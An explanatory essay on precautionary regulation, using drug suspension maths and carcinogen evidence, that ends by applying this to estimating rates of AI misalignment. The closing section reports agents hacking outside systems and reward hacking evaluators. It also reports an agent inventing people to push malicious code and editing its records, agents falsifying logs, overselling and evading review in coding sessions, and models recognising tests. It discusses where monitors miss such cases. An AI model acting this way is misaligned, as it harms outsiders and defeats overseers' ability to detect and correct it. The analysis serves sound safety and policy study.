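The regulator can now compare r* with the plausible range for the true rate. If the range is 0.5 to 5 deaths per 1,000, it lies entirely above the r* of 0.25, so the drug should be suspended. A study that narrowed the range would not change the decision. If the range is 0.01 to 0.1, the drug should stay on sale, though a less restrictive measure might still be worthwhile. The decision is hard when a wide range crosses r*, such as 0.02 to 2. If the range crosses r* but is narrow, say 0.2 to 0.3, the choice matters much less because either decision would be nearly right.

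The inputs are partly judgements, and C is often the hardest to estimate. The formula also counts all deaths equally, although the patients who would die without the drug are different people from those it would kill. Some regulators may feel more responsible for one group than for the other. The calculation can't settle whether they should, but to use it they have to state how many lives they expect to lose on each side.

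### When the range crosses the break-even rate

When the rate could be anywhere from 0.02 to 2 deaths per 1,000, the decision depends on how likely the different rates are. Suppose the regulator spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the rate is as likely to be between 0.02 and 0.2 as between 0.2 and 2. The rate then has about a 55% chance of being below r*. But the average rate is about 0.43, well above r*, because rates near the top of the range would cause so many more deaths. In expectation, the suspension would prevent about 17 deaths a year and cause 10, so it is worth imposing even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

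This result is sensitive to how the regulator distributes probability across that scale. If the regulator puts three-quarters of the probability in the lower half, the average falls to about 0.25 and the two courses are almost equally good. The data may not favour either weighting. In that case more research is very valuable, but the regulator still has to decide what to do in the meantime.

In a simpler version of the example, there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless, a 25% chance that it kills 0.05 users per 1,000 a year, and a 25% chance that it kills 1 per 1,000. A two-year study will show which is true. Suspending the drug would cause a net 10 deaths a year in the first case and 6 in the second, but prevent a net 70 in the third. On average, it would prevent a net 11 deaths a year. The table compares the results of three policies over ten years with those of leaving the drug on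 sale throughout.

| Policy | Net lives saved, years 1–2 | Net lives saved, years 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend now and never review | 22 | 88 | 110 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Suspend now, then follow the study | 22 | 140 | 162 |

Suspending the drug first and reviewing the decision after the study gives the best result, provided that the regulator can reverse the suspension and the study can continue while it is in force. If the drug has the highest death rate in the range, 200 users will die while the regulator waits two years for the study, and a suspension would have saved 160 of them. The study is still valuable because there is a 75% chance that it will show the suspension to be a mistake.

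### Steps that are hard to undo

Either condition can fail. The company might close its only factory, or the study might need patients who are taking the drug. In either case, the regulator has to choose between the first two policies in the table, and waiting is better by 30 lives. RotaShield is a real example of the first problem. Its suspension began as a postponement, but the vaccine never returned.

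Two papers in 1974 worked out the general principle. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain and knowledge will improve. A planner who leaves the land alone can still build on it later, but one who builds can't restore it. They showed that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should therefore develop only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost by an additional amount. This amount, which they called quasi-option value, is the value of being able to use later information. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result, that planners who replace each uncertain outcome with its average will choose irreversible projects too often. A regulator would make this mistake by imposing a permanent suspension because it saves an average of 11 lives a year, without considering the study.

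The principle favours whichever step is easier to reverse, and that may be a ban. Suppose the product is a pesticide that builds up in groundwater, with the same costs and probabilities as the drug. In the most dangerous case, two more years of use would cause 20 additional deaths a year for the following eight years, which no later ban could prevent. This lowers the expected value of waiting by 40 lives, from 140 to 100. Even an irreversible ban would now be better than waiting. Arrow and Fisher's point is about losing the ability to choose later; the deaths themselves are also irreversible, but the formula already counts them in L.

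Talbot Page, another economist, applied similar reasoning to toxic chemicals in 1978. He argued that people who demand strong proof before restricting a chemical treat it like a defendant in a criminal trial, where convicting the innocent is much worse than acquitting the guilty. With toxic chemicals, failing to restrict a harmful substance is often the worse error, and the people harmed are usually not the ones who profit from the product.

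If the invented drug would kill 1 user per 1,000 when the hazard is real, then by the break-even formula suspension is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.125. A regulator who faced many such drugs, each with a p of 0.125, could suspend seven harmless ones for every dangerous one and still break even. If the drugs were more useful, C would be higher and the regulator could justify fewer false positives.

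### How often early warnings have proved right

One way to estimate p is to check whether earlier warnings proved correct. *Chemicals and cancer in humans* (Huff, 1993) identified nearly 30 agents that scientists had found to cause cancer in animals before there was evidence that they caused it in people.

These 30 successes show that animal tests can give useful warnings, but we can't calculate a success rate because we don't know how many animal carcinogens turned out to be harmless to people. Huff said that just under 1,000 agents had been adequately tested in animals and that some human data existed for only 20 to 25% of them.

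*Response of experimental animals to human carcinogens*, by Wilbourn, Haroun and colleagues at IARC (1986), gives the clearest figures on this problem. Of 44 chemicals, drugs and mixtures with sufficient or limited evidence of causing cancer in people, 84% had also produced a response in animals. This is the sensitivity of the tests, the share of human carcinogens that they detect. The 84% must include agents with only limited animal evidence, because just 26 of the 44 had sufficient animal evidence. To estimate p, a regulator needs the reverse figure, the share of animal carcinogens that cause cancer in people.

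Their counts show why nobody could calculate the rate. In addition to those 26 agents, IARC had found sufficient animal evidence for 216 chemicals that had either no human data (126) or inadequate human data (90). So 26 of 242 animal carcinogens, or 11%, had at least limited support from human studies. No adequate human study had been done on the other 89%, so the counts include no chemical for which good human studies had found no effect. The share of these animal carcinogens that are human hazards could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly all.

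IARC also chooses agents because people already suspect them of causing cancer, and Wilbourn and colleagues warned that its files therefore cannot be used to calculate a correlation between animal and human results. Six years later, Vainio and Wilbourn (1992), in *Identification of carcinogens within the IARC monograph program*, counted some 250 rodent carcinogens and fewer than 50 agents with an established causal link to human cancer. They noted that human data were still missing or inadequate for the great majority of chemicals.

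Another approach is to see how expert ratings changed over time. Siemiatycki, Richardson and colleagues (2004), in *Listing Occupational Carcinogens*, took 28 workplace agents that IARC rated as definite human carcinogens by 2003 and looked up their earlier ratings. A World Health Organization panel had in effect treated 13 of them as definite in 1964. In 1987 IARC rated 19 as definite and four more as probable. (That makes 82%, although the article rounds it to "nearly 90%".)

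This starts from today's carcinogens and looks back, so it can't show how many early suspicions were never confirmed. Following the same data forward from 1987 gives a partial answer. Of the 22 agents that IARC rated as probable carcinogens in 1987 and still listed in 2003, four had become definite, 16 were still probable and two had dropped to possible. Of 70 rated as possible, one had become definite, six had become probable and 63 had not changed. These counts omit any agent that had been dropped from the lists, as glass wool was in 2002. Siemiatycki and colleagues found rather few downgrades of any kind, and at least one was later reversed. Acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, was one of the two agents that dropped from probable to possible, but IARC moved it to Group 1 (definite) in 2024.

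A stable rating is weak evidence that the original suspicion was right, because often nobody has done the study that could change the rating. Siemiatycki and colleagues note that only a small fraction of workplace agents have had adequate epidemiological study. They also report that most recognised occupational carcinogens first came under suspicion through doctors' case reports, but that finding leaves out the clusters that turned out to be chance.

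### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which somebody claimed that a government had regulated a harmless activity. They found 88, many of them from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They checked each case against the available scientific reviews and counted it as a false positive only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected harm did not exist.

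Their list of cases breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| No regulator acted | 11 |
| The critics considered only some of the possible harms | 7 |
| The measure traded one risk for another | 6 |
| False positive | 4 |

The four false positives were the US warning label on saccharin, the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, the FDA's long reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between".

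The review shows that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable, since they include acid rain, radon in houses and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. The rate of false positives is much less clear. In the settled cases, real risks outnumber false positives by 28 to four, so 88% of the warnings were right. That figure would fall to 44% if all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, or rise to 94% if they all turned out to be real. Many of these cases will probably stay uncertain, because proving that something is harmless is so hard. While IARC had a class for agents that probably do not cause cancer, it put only one substance in it.

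The sample is also biased in both directions. Critics picked these cases because they thought the alarms were false, so real risks should be rarer among them than among regulated hazards in general. But some entries, such as "pesticides" and "air pollution in the USA", are too broad for anyone to have classified them as harmless. A real risk can also be too small to justify the rule against it. Hansen and Tickner counted acid rain as a real risk because it damaged certain sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir, but that finding does not establish that the controls were worth their cost.

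They also exclude alarms that did harm without leading to regulation. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Large studies later found no link. The episode is a reason for officials to be careful about how they announce an unconfirmed hazard.

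The review appeared in a European Environment Agency series about warnings that governments had ignored. Another chapter, *More or less precaution?*, attributes opposition to precaution partly to vested interests and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that their classifications are partly subjective and published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise.

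Even if false positives are as rare as Hansen and Tickner believe, regulators may not be choosing well. In the example of the invented drug, a regulator could accept seven false positives for each real hazard when the death rate was 1 per 1,000. A regulator who hardly ever makes such a mistake may be waiting too long. Hansen and Tickner suggest something similar when they say that agencies have accepted more false negatives by concentrating on avoiding false positives.

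None of these records gives a single value for p, but the decision about the invented drug does not require one. If p is 0.4, the break-even rate is about 0.31 deaths per 1,000, and if p is 0.9 it is about 0.14. Even at 0.11, the lower bound from the 1986 figures, it is only about 1.1. The plausible range for r ran from 0.02 to 2, a factor of 100, so uncertainty about p matters less than uncertainty about the rate. The track records provide very little information about the rate, because an agent that causes cancer in people counts as a success for the animal test whether it causes ten cases a year or ten thousand.

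### Benzene and the cost of demanding both kinds of evidence

A regulator could try to raise p by requiring human and animal evidence to agree before acting, though the wait can last decades. According to *Benzene-induced Cancers* (Huff, 2007), doctors first reported cancer in people exposed to benzene in the late 1920s, but researchers did not conclusively report it in animals until 1979. Industry used the gap to argue against relying on animal tests.

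The early human evidence was weak because it consisted of individual cases. It became stronger in 1938, when Penati and Vigliani in Turin published the first estimates of how often workers exposed to benzene developed leukaemia. The review *Leukemia and Benzene* reports that they had found 10 cases of leukaemia and 60 of aplastic anaemia over about ten years. Vigliani and his colleagues later recorded 11 deaths from leukaemia among workers surveyed in Milan and 13 in Pavia. Between 1955 and 1960, about two decades after the Turin report, shoemakers in Istanbul switched from petroleum-based glue to one containing benzene, and doctors there then began to see leukaemia among them.

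Huff attributes the delay in the animal evidence mainly to badly designed and conducted experiments. The first tumours that rats developed were in the Zymbal gland, which is in the ear canal and which people do not have as a distinct organ, and industry argued that the result was irrelevant to humans. Huff, Haseman and colleagues (1989), in *Multiple-site carcinogenicity of benzene in Fischer 344 rats and B6C3F1 mice*, later gave three doses to groups of 60 rats and 60 mice of each sex and found cancers at several sites. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* reports that IARC had already classified benzene as a human carcinogen in 1982 because of studies in people. In 1986 Wilbourn and colleagues still listed the animal evidence as limited.

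A regulator who insisted on both kinds of evidence would have waited at least 41 years after the Turin report. Nobody can say how many leukaemias an earlier restriction would have prevented. Doctors already knew that benzene destroyed bone marrow, so governments had a good reason to restrict it even without evidence of cancer, but many were slow to do so. The animal evidence did not bring quick agreement either, since the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's stricter benzene limit the following year for lack of a risk estimate.

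Benzidine, a chemical used to make dyes, had a similar history. Investigators traced bladder tumours at a dye factory to it in 1927, but others blamed the mixture of chemicals the workers handled, and experiments on mice and rats did not produce the cancer. Dogs developed bladder tumours in a study reported in 1950. According to *Benzidin und seine Salze*, a German review of the evidence behind workplace limits, companies responded with better hygiene, and production ended only in 1962 in England and 1967 in Germany. The negative results in mice and rats explain part of that delay, but companies kept making benzidine for more than a decade after the dog study.

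A rule that required sufficient evidence from both humans and animals would have excluded 10 of the 28 definite workplace carcinogens in the 2004 list. Eight of them, including arsenic, soot and wood dust, had less than sufficient animal evidence at their latest IARC review. The other two, ethylene oxide and dioxin, had only limited human evidence.

Requiring evidence from both animal tests and human studies would prevent some false positives, including the warning label on saccharin, but it would also miss more real hazards. If each method detects 80% of real hazards, independently of the other, a regulator who acts on either will catch 96%, and one who requires both will catch 64%. Requiring both makes sense when false positives do a lot of harm, but it should not be the default for a substance like benzene, where evidence was missing because the experiments were poor.

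The same argument has since come up over formaldehyde, which some studies link to leukaemia in workers. Sceptics point out that animals given formaldehyde did not develop leukaemia. *More lessons from early warnings* (2016), published in The Synergist, a magazine for workplace health specialists, argues that this result should carry no weight because benzene does not cause leukaemia in that kind of test either. "Little weight" would be easier to defend than "no weight", since one known failure does not make a test useless, although benzene is the best-established chemical cause of the disease.

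### The risks that precaution creates

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle because restrictions can cause harm too. Delaying a new drug may protect some patients from side effects while others die for lack of treatment. If a principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because some dangers are easier to picture than others, so they notice a patient killed by a drug but not one who would have lived if it had been on sale.

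One example is the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, led officials to stop the campaign after about 40 million people had been vaccinated. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases of the syndrome, including six deaths. It appeared in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

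That outcome does not prove that the decision was wrong. According to Hansen and Tickner, the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion in deaths, illness and lost work. The campaign cost around $225 million, including later compensation and legal costs. If vaccination could have halved the cost of another pandemic like that of 1968, the campaign was worthwhile as long as the chance of one was above about 12%. Experts at the time had some reason to think it was, because every new flu strain on record had caused a major epidemic.

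One member of the advisory committee suggested a less drastic option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have avoided almost all the side effects. But the director of the Center for Disease Control and some committee members thought that distribution would take too long once people began to fall ill. In 1957, only about a quarter of the vaccine had been used before the major outbreaks. New evidence is useful only if officials are willing to change their decision because of it. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. The officials running the programme knew of this result and went ahead.

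Sunstein's objection is a strong one against a principle that ignores the harm done by restrictions. It has much less force against a regulator who uses the break-even rate, because C already includes that harm. Such a regulator can also look for measures with a lower C. Suppose that a warning label on the invented drug would cost 0.5 lives a year, because a few patients would stop taking a medicine they need, and would prevent 20% of the fatal reactions. Its break-even rate is

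r* = 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.2 × 100,000 × 1) = 0.00005

or 0.05 deaths per 1,000, a fifth of the rate for a suspension. The regulator can therefore justify a warning on much weaker evidence. But having this option also makes the suspension harder to justify. Suspending the drug would cost 9.5 more lives than the warning and prevent another 60% of the reactions, so it is the better choice only above about 0.32 deaths per 1,000, instead of 0.25.

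A measure with a low C is no use if it also prevents very little. If patients ignored the label and it prevented only 1% of the reactions, its break-even rate would be 1 death per 1,000, four times the rate for suspension. The break-even rate depends on the ratio of C to e, and a regulator who chooses a mild measure for its low C may forget to check e.

US regulation of nitrites shows how a graded measure can work. Nitrites keep cured meat free of the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can also form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. In the late 1970s officials considered a ban and rejected it because no other preservative did the same job. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the formation of nitrosamines. It monitored plants and helped those that had difficulty complying. Within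 a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines. Changes across the industry eventually reduced residual nitrite in cured meat to about a fifth of its earlier level without weakening the protection against botulism. The measure reduced the danger but did not end it, since cured meat is still a cancer hazard according to IARC's 2015 classification.

A provisional measure also limits the harm from a wrong decision. It may do as much harm each year as a permanent one, but for fewer years. In the ten-year example, suspending a harmless drug leads to 100 deaths if nobody reviews the decision and 20 if the study ends the suspension after two years. Two of Hansen and Tickner's four false positives cast doubt on their argument that mistaken restrictions are usually short-lived because over-regulation "can be quickly caught". The saccharin label lasted until 2000.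 The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983, two years after a World Health Organization review had found irradiated food safe.

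## What has been shown about AI misalignment, and what is known of its rate

To use the break-even calculation, a regulator needs at least a rough range for the rate of harm. There is good evidence that AI misalignment can cause some harms, but very little evidence for estimating such a range. Most of the evidence concerns AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser and work through a task in many steps with little supervision. Investigators can usually read both a record of what an agent did and its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out its next step.

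### Staged tests

In 2025 Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published tests in which AI models worked as assistants at a fictional company. In one scenario a model could blackmail an executive, and in another it could send confidential files to a competitor. Some of the models took the harmful option.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat both scenarios with newer models. The researchers were testing a prompt format meant to improve how models reason about ethical choices, and they predicted in advance that it would reduce harmful actions. However, the models took few harmful actions even without it. Every model refused to steal the files, with or without the new format. In the blackmail scenario, some answers hit the length limit, apparently partway through a refusal. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder scenarios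 that are less widely known.

The refusals could mean that newer models no longer behave this way. They could also mean that the models have learned how to respond to these particular stories, which had been public for about a year and may have entered their training data. A test that uses a famous scenario can't distinguish between the two.

*SchemeArena* (2026) tries to make staged tests of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, more systematic. It varies the features of a scenario separately to see which conditions lead agents to scheme of their own accord, which help them scheme successfully when given guidance, and whether knowing about a monitor deters them. It also checks whether agents that reason about scheming go on to do it. Another language model generates the output of the agents' tools, so the agents can't harm anything real and all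 face the same simulator.

This design can show that scheming is more common under one condition than another, but not how common it is in ordinary use, because the researchers decide how often each condition occurs. The high-dose animal test has the same limitation.

### Misbehaviour that developed in training

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. They give the model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If a shortcut earns a high score, it becomes more common too, which researchers call reward hacking. In one well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle, collecting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

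OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious version. The company reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to an experimental model it calls Internal Model 1. As training went on, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, exploited a flaw in the testing interface to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. The question of whether this was allowed had come up briefly in its chain of thought.

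Agents also began to communicate in ways OpenAI had not authorised. The company had trained some agents to work together and believes that others, which had no communication tools, generalised from this and found side channels. Severe cases became more frequent over the run.

The cheating arose from ordinary training, without anyone constructing a situation to tempt the agents, and the training then rewarded it. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. That caution is reasonable, because a model may find more shortcuts as it becomes more capable, whether or not training rewards them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the evaluation organisation METR says that outsiders investigating such questions would need to search the training data to count similar incidents. Ideally, they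 would also remove parts of the data, train again and see whether the behaviour changed.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks by setting agents a security challenge on them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

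Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

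Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden it. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence at a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way.

In a larger incident earlier that month, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000,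 and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR says that none of the removals it objected to affected its main conclusions.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through shared infrastructure, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to fool the program that scored their work, and METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. They expected it to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, but OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

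Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. OpenAI reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

### The Medicare website

In June 2026 another experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicine, and that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident "during internal training and evaluation" rather than in ordinary use.

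The model's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model had trouble finding the figures and then took unauthorised steps to get them. It obtained internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. The company's review also found activity on the websites of three other Australian agencies, though some of the material there was already public.

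This case is closer to ordinary use than either of the security evaluations, because the agent was asked a harmless question about health spending, whereas a hacking challenge already directs an agent towards hacking. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) explains that OpenAI bases such tasks on the detailed questions users might ask. But the model was not intended for release and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the similar research tasks that ended without an intrusion.

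### Why 10 runs in 122 is not a deployment rate

AISI's figures include the total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4.5% to 14%. Neither that rate nor that range should be read as the chance that an agent in ordinary use will attack somebody.

The interval covers only chance variation among runs like these, and it was calculated as if the runs were independent. They were not entirely so, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed the instructions. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval, even for predicting the results of another round of the same test.

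The 8% also combines models that behaved very differently. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models had no such cases in a combined 44 runs, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a rate of up to about 7%. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the overall figure might well have been above 20%.

The conditions also differed from those of ordinary use. AISI had chosen difficult hacking tasks, given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It did this to find out what the models could do at their most capable. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

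To turn the test result into a deployment rate, someone would need at least two more numbers. Let f be the share of real uses that resemble the test, t the rate of misbehaviour in such uses without safeguards, and s the share of attempts that the safeguards fail to stop. The deployment rate from uses of this kind is then

f × t × s

The test estimates t at about 0.08. If f is between one in a million and one in a thousand, and s is between 1% and 50%, the deployment rate could be anywhere from about 1 in a billion to 1 in 25,000. The ranges for f and s are invented, but nobody has published better ones. The deployment rate's range spans a factor of 50,000, while the interval for t spans a factor of only about three, so running the test another thousand times would hardly narrow the range for the deployment rate.

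The formula also leaves out misbehaviour in uses that do not resemble the test. The Medicare case suggests that these can't simply be ignored.

### A count from real coding sessions

The best available figures on misalignment in ordinary use concern programmers who work with coding agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

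They counted two kinds of misbehaviour. In overselling, an agent gives a misleading account of its success, for instance by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. In monitor evasion, an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission. They classed a case as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product.

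People would have needed a very long time to read every session, so the researchers wrote detailed rubrics and had a language model apply them. While developing the rubrics, they checked samples themselves and used a second model to argue against each severe finding. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. The denominator for the 1.9% is unclear, because the researchers apply it to the SWE-chat sessions in one place and to all the transcripts in another. If both figures apply to the whole set, each represents about 160 sessions.

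In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software design. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and recorded them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

These are deployment rates in the strict sense, but they depend heavily on whose sessions the researchers had. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written unusually explicit rules about review. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1%. But many sessions had no check for an agent to evade. If only half of all sessions had one, the rate among those would be about 3.8%. Both calculations are valid, but they measure different things, and a regulator would have to decide which one matters.

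The data also contain errors in both directions. The researchers probably missed some cases, because they told the judging model to treat unclear severity as not severe and found misleading omissions hard to detect. But some users seem to have accepted the skipped checks as a convenience, so the agents were arguably doing what those users wanted. The researchers also warn against comparing models on these data because different models did different work.

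The table compares the counts.

| Setting | What investigators counted | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI security test, July 2026 | Runs with unsanctioned action against real targets | 10 | 122 runs |
| OpenAI security evaluation, July 2026 (METR) | Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 | Tens of thousands of agents |
| OpenAI research tasks, June 2026 (Anews) | Australian government bodies whose websites the models accessed | 4 | Number of tasks unknown |
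| Real coding sessions (Transluce) | Sessions with severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | Up to 8,600 sessions |
| Real coding sessions (Transluce) | Sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% | Up to 8,600 sessions |

The only rates from ordinary use are for the milder harms. They are little help in estimating how often agents attack outsiders, which Transluce did not try to count. Even if it had checked all 8,600 sessions for such attacks and found none, it could have ruled out only a rate above about 1 in 2,900.

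The Hugging Face figures are hard to treat as a rate. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 700 is 3.5% of them, but those 700 did not act independently, because they were reading the same message board. If nobody had started the board, there might have been no attack. When one agent's misbehaviour makes another's more likely, the worst days can be very bad even if the average rate is very low.

### Missed cases and false alarms

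To show that its model attacks outsiders in fewer than one in a million uses, a developer needs about three million uses with no detected attack, or about six million if its monitors would catch only half of the attacks.

A popular model can reach that many uses quickly, but checking them reliably is difficult. Suppose the true rate is one in a million, and the monitor catches half of the cases but also raises a false alarm once in every thousand harmless uses. Six million uses would then produce about 6,000 false alarms and three real detections. Someone has to review them all, and a reviewer who has dismissed 2,000 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the next real case too.

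Nobody has published a good estimate of the share of serious cases that monitors catch, and the incidents of 2026 are not encouraging. An OpenAI agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. An internal team saw some of this activity later that month, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what the activity meant. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the decisive alert only on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. The company discovered the June activity on Australian websites in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation. Australia's prime minister said his government heard nothing until 10 September, and the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

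AISI stopped its evaluation more quickly, within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and the alert came from general security monitoring, which had detected traffic passing through an anonymity network.

Doctors fail to report most drug reactions, but AI misbehaviour can also go uncounted because the AI system hides it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. There were too many long transcripts for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. If a model is more likely to conceal serious misbehaviour than trivial misbehaviour, monitors will miss a larger share of the serious cases.

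A developer could estimate its detection rate by planting known examples of misbehaviour among real records and counting how many the monitors flag. This would be much better than a guess, but the estimate would probably be too high because people can only plant the kinds of misbehaviour they have already thought of. After the incident, OpenAI used what it had learned about the behaviour involved to improve its monitors, which should help most if the same behaviour happens again.

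### Models that recognise tests

A language model may detect signs of a test, such as an implausible company or a conveniently placed secret, and respond to the test instead of the situation it describes. Toxicity studies on laboratory rats don't have this problem, because a rat can't work out that it is in a study.

Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves in 1% of all test runs, it would misbehave in 5% of comparable real situations. Three thousand runs without misbehaviour would normally rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, but here only the 600 or so runs that the model did not recognise as tests would be informative, so the limit rises to 1 in 200. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs without misbehaviour would set an upper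 limit on its rate of misbehaviour outside tests.

An agent that thinks it is inside a game may also behave worse, because it may do things to imaginary people that it would not do to real ones. AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the situation was fictional. It describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agents thought the situation was fictional, the 8% might overstate how often they would behave this way when they knew the people were real. That would be only partly reassuring, because the maintainer who received the malicious code was real whatever the agent believed.

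Transluce studied real sessions partly to avoid this problem, since they contained no test for the model to recognise. But a model may also behave differently when it thinks someone is monitoring it, and users often watch coding agents at work. *SchemeArena* examines, among other questions, whether awareness of monitoring suppresses scheming.

### Models replaced before anyone can measure them

IARC could wait for decades of studies on benzene because benzene did not change, but a developer may replace a language model within a few months of releasing it. The models in *SchemeArena*, published in September 2026, include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and early 2025. That delay is short for epidemiology, but developers had already released several newer generations of models by then.

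Because developers often reuse data and training methods, measurements of an old model are some guide to its successor, but they can also mislead. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. In its July test, Mythos 5 misbehaved in a fifth of its runs and five other models never did, so a rate measured on any of those five would have been a poor forecast for Mythos 5.

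Some of the models involved will never be deployed, so their rate of misalignment in deployment cannot be measured. OpenAI built the main model in the Hugging Face incident for internal research and quarantined it afterwards. The model was never released, but the public was still exposed to it because it reached outside systems. For models like this, the relevant rate is the one in training and testing, and only the developer has the records needed to calculate it.

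Measurement can still be useful when models are replaced often. Transluce's rubrics, for example, can be applied to each new model, and a regulator might learn more from a series of rough estimates than from one precise figure for a model that people no longer use. But the estimates would have to come within weeks of release, and mild, common misbehaviour is easier to measure in that time than serious, rare misbehaviour. Harms that emerge slowly, such as a hidden flaw in a program that somebody exploits two years later, would not have been counted by the time the model was withdrawn.

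### A comparison with IARC's three streams

The evidence on misalignment roughly matches IARC's three streams. Staged tests resemble animal experiments, since both use artificial conditions that make a harm easier to see. OpenAI's training records resemble mechanistic evidence because they suggest how the behaviour develops. The incidents are like case reports, and Transluce's count is closest to epidemiology, although it has no comparison group.

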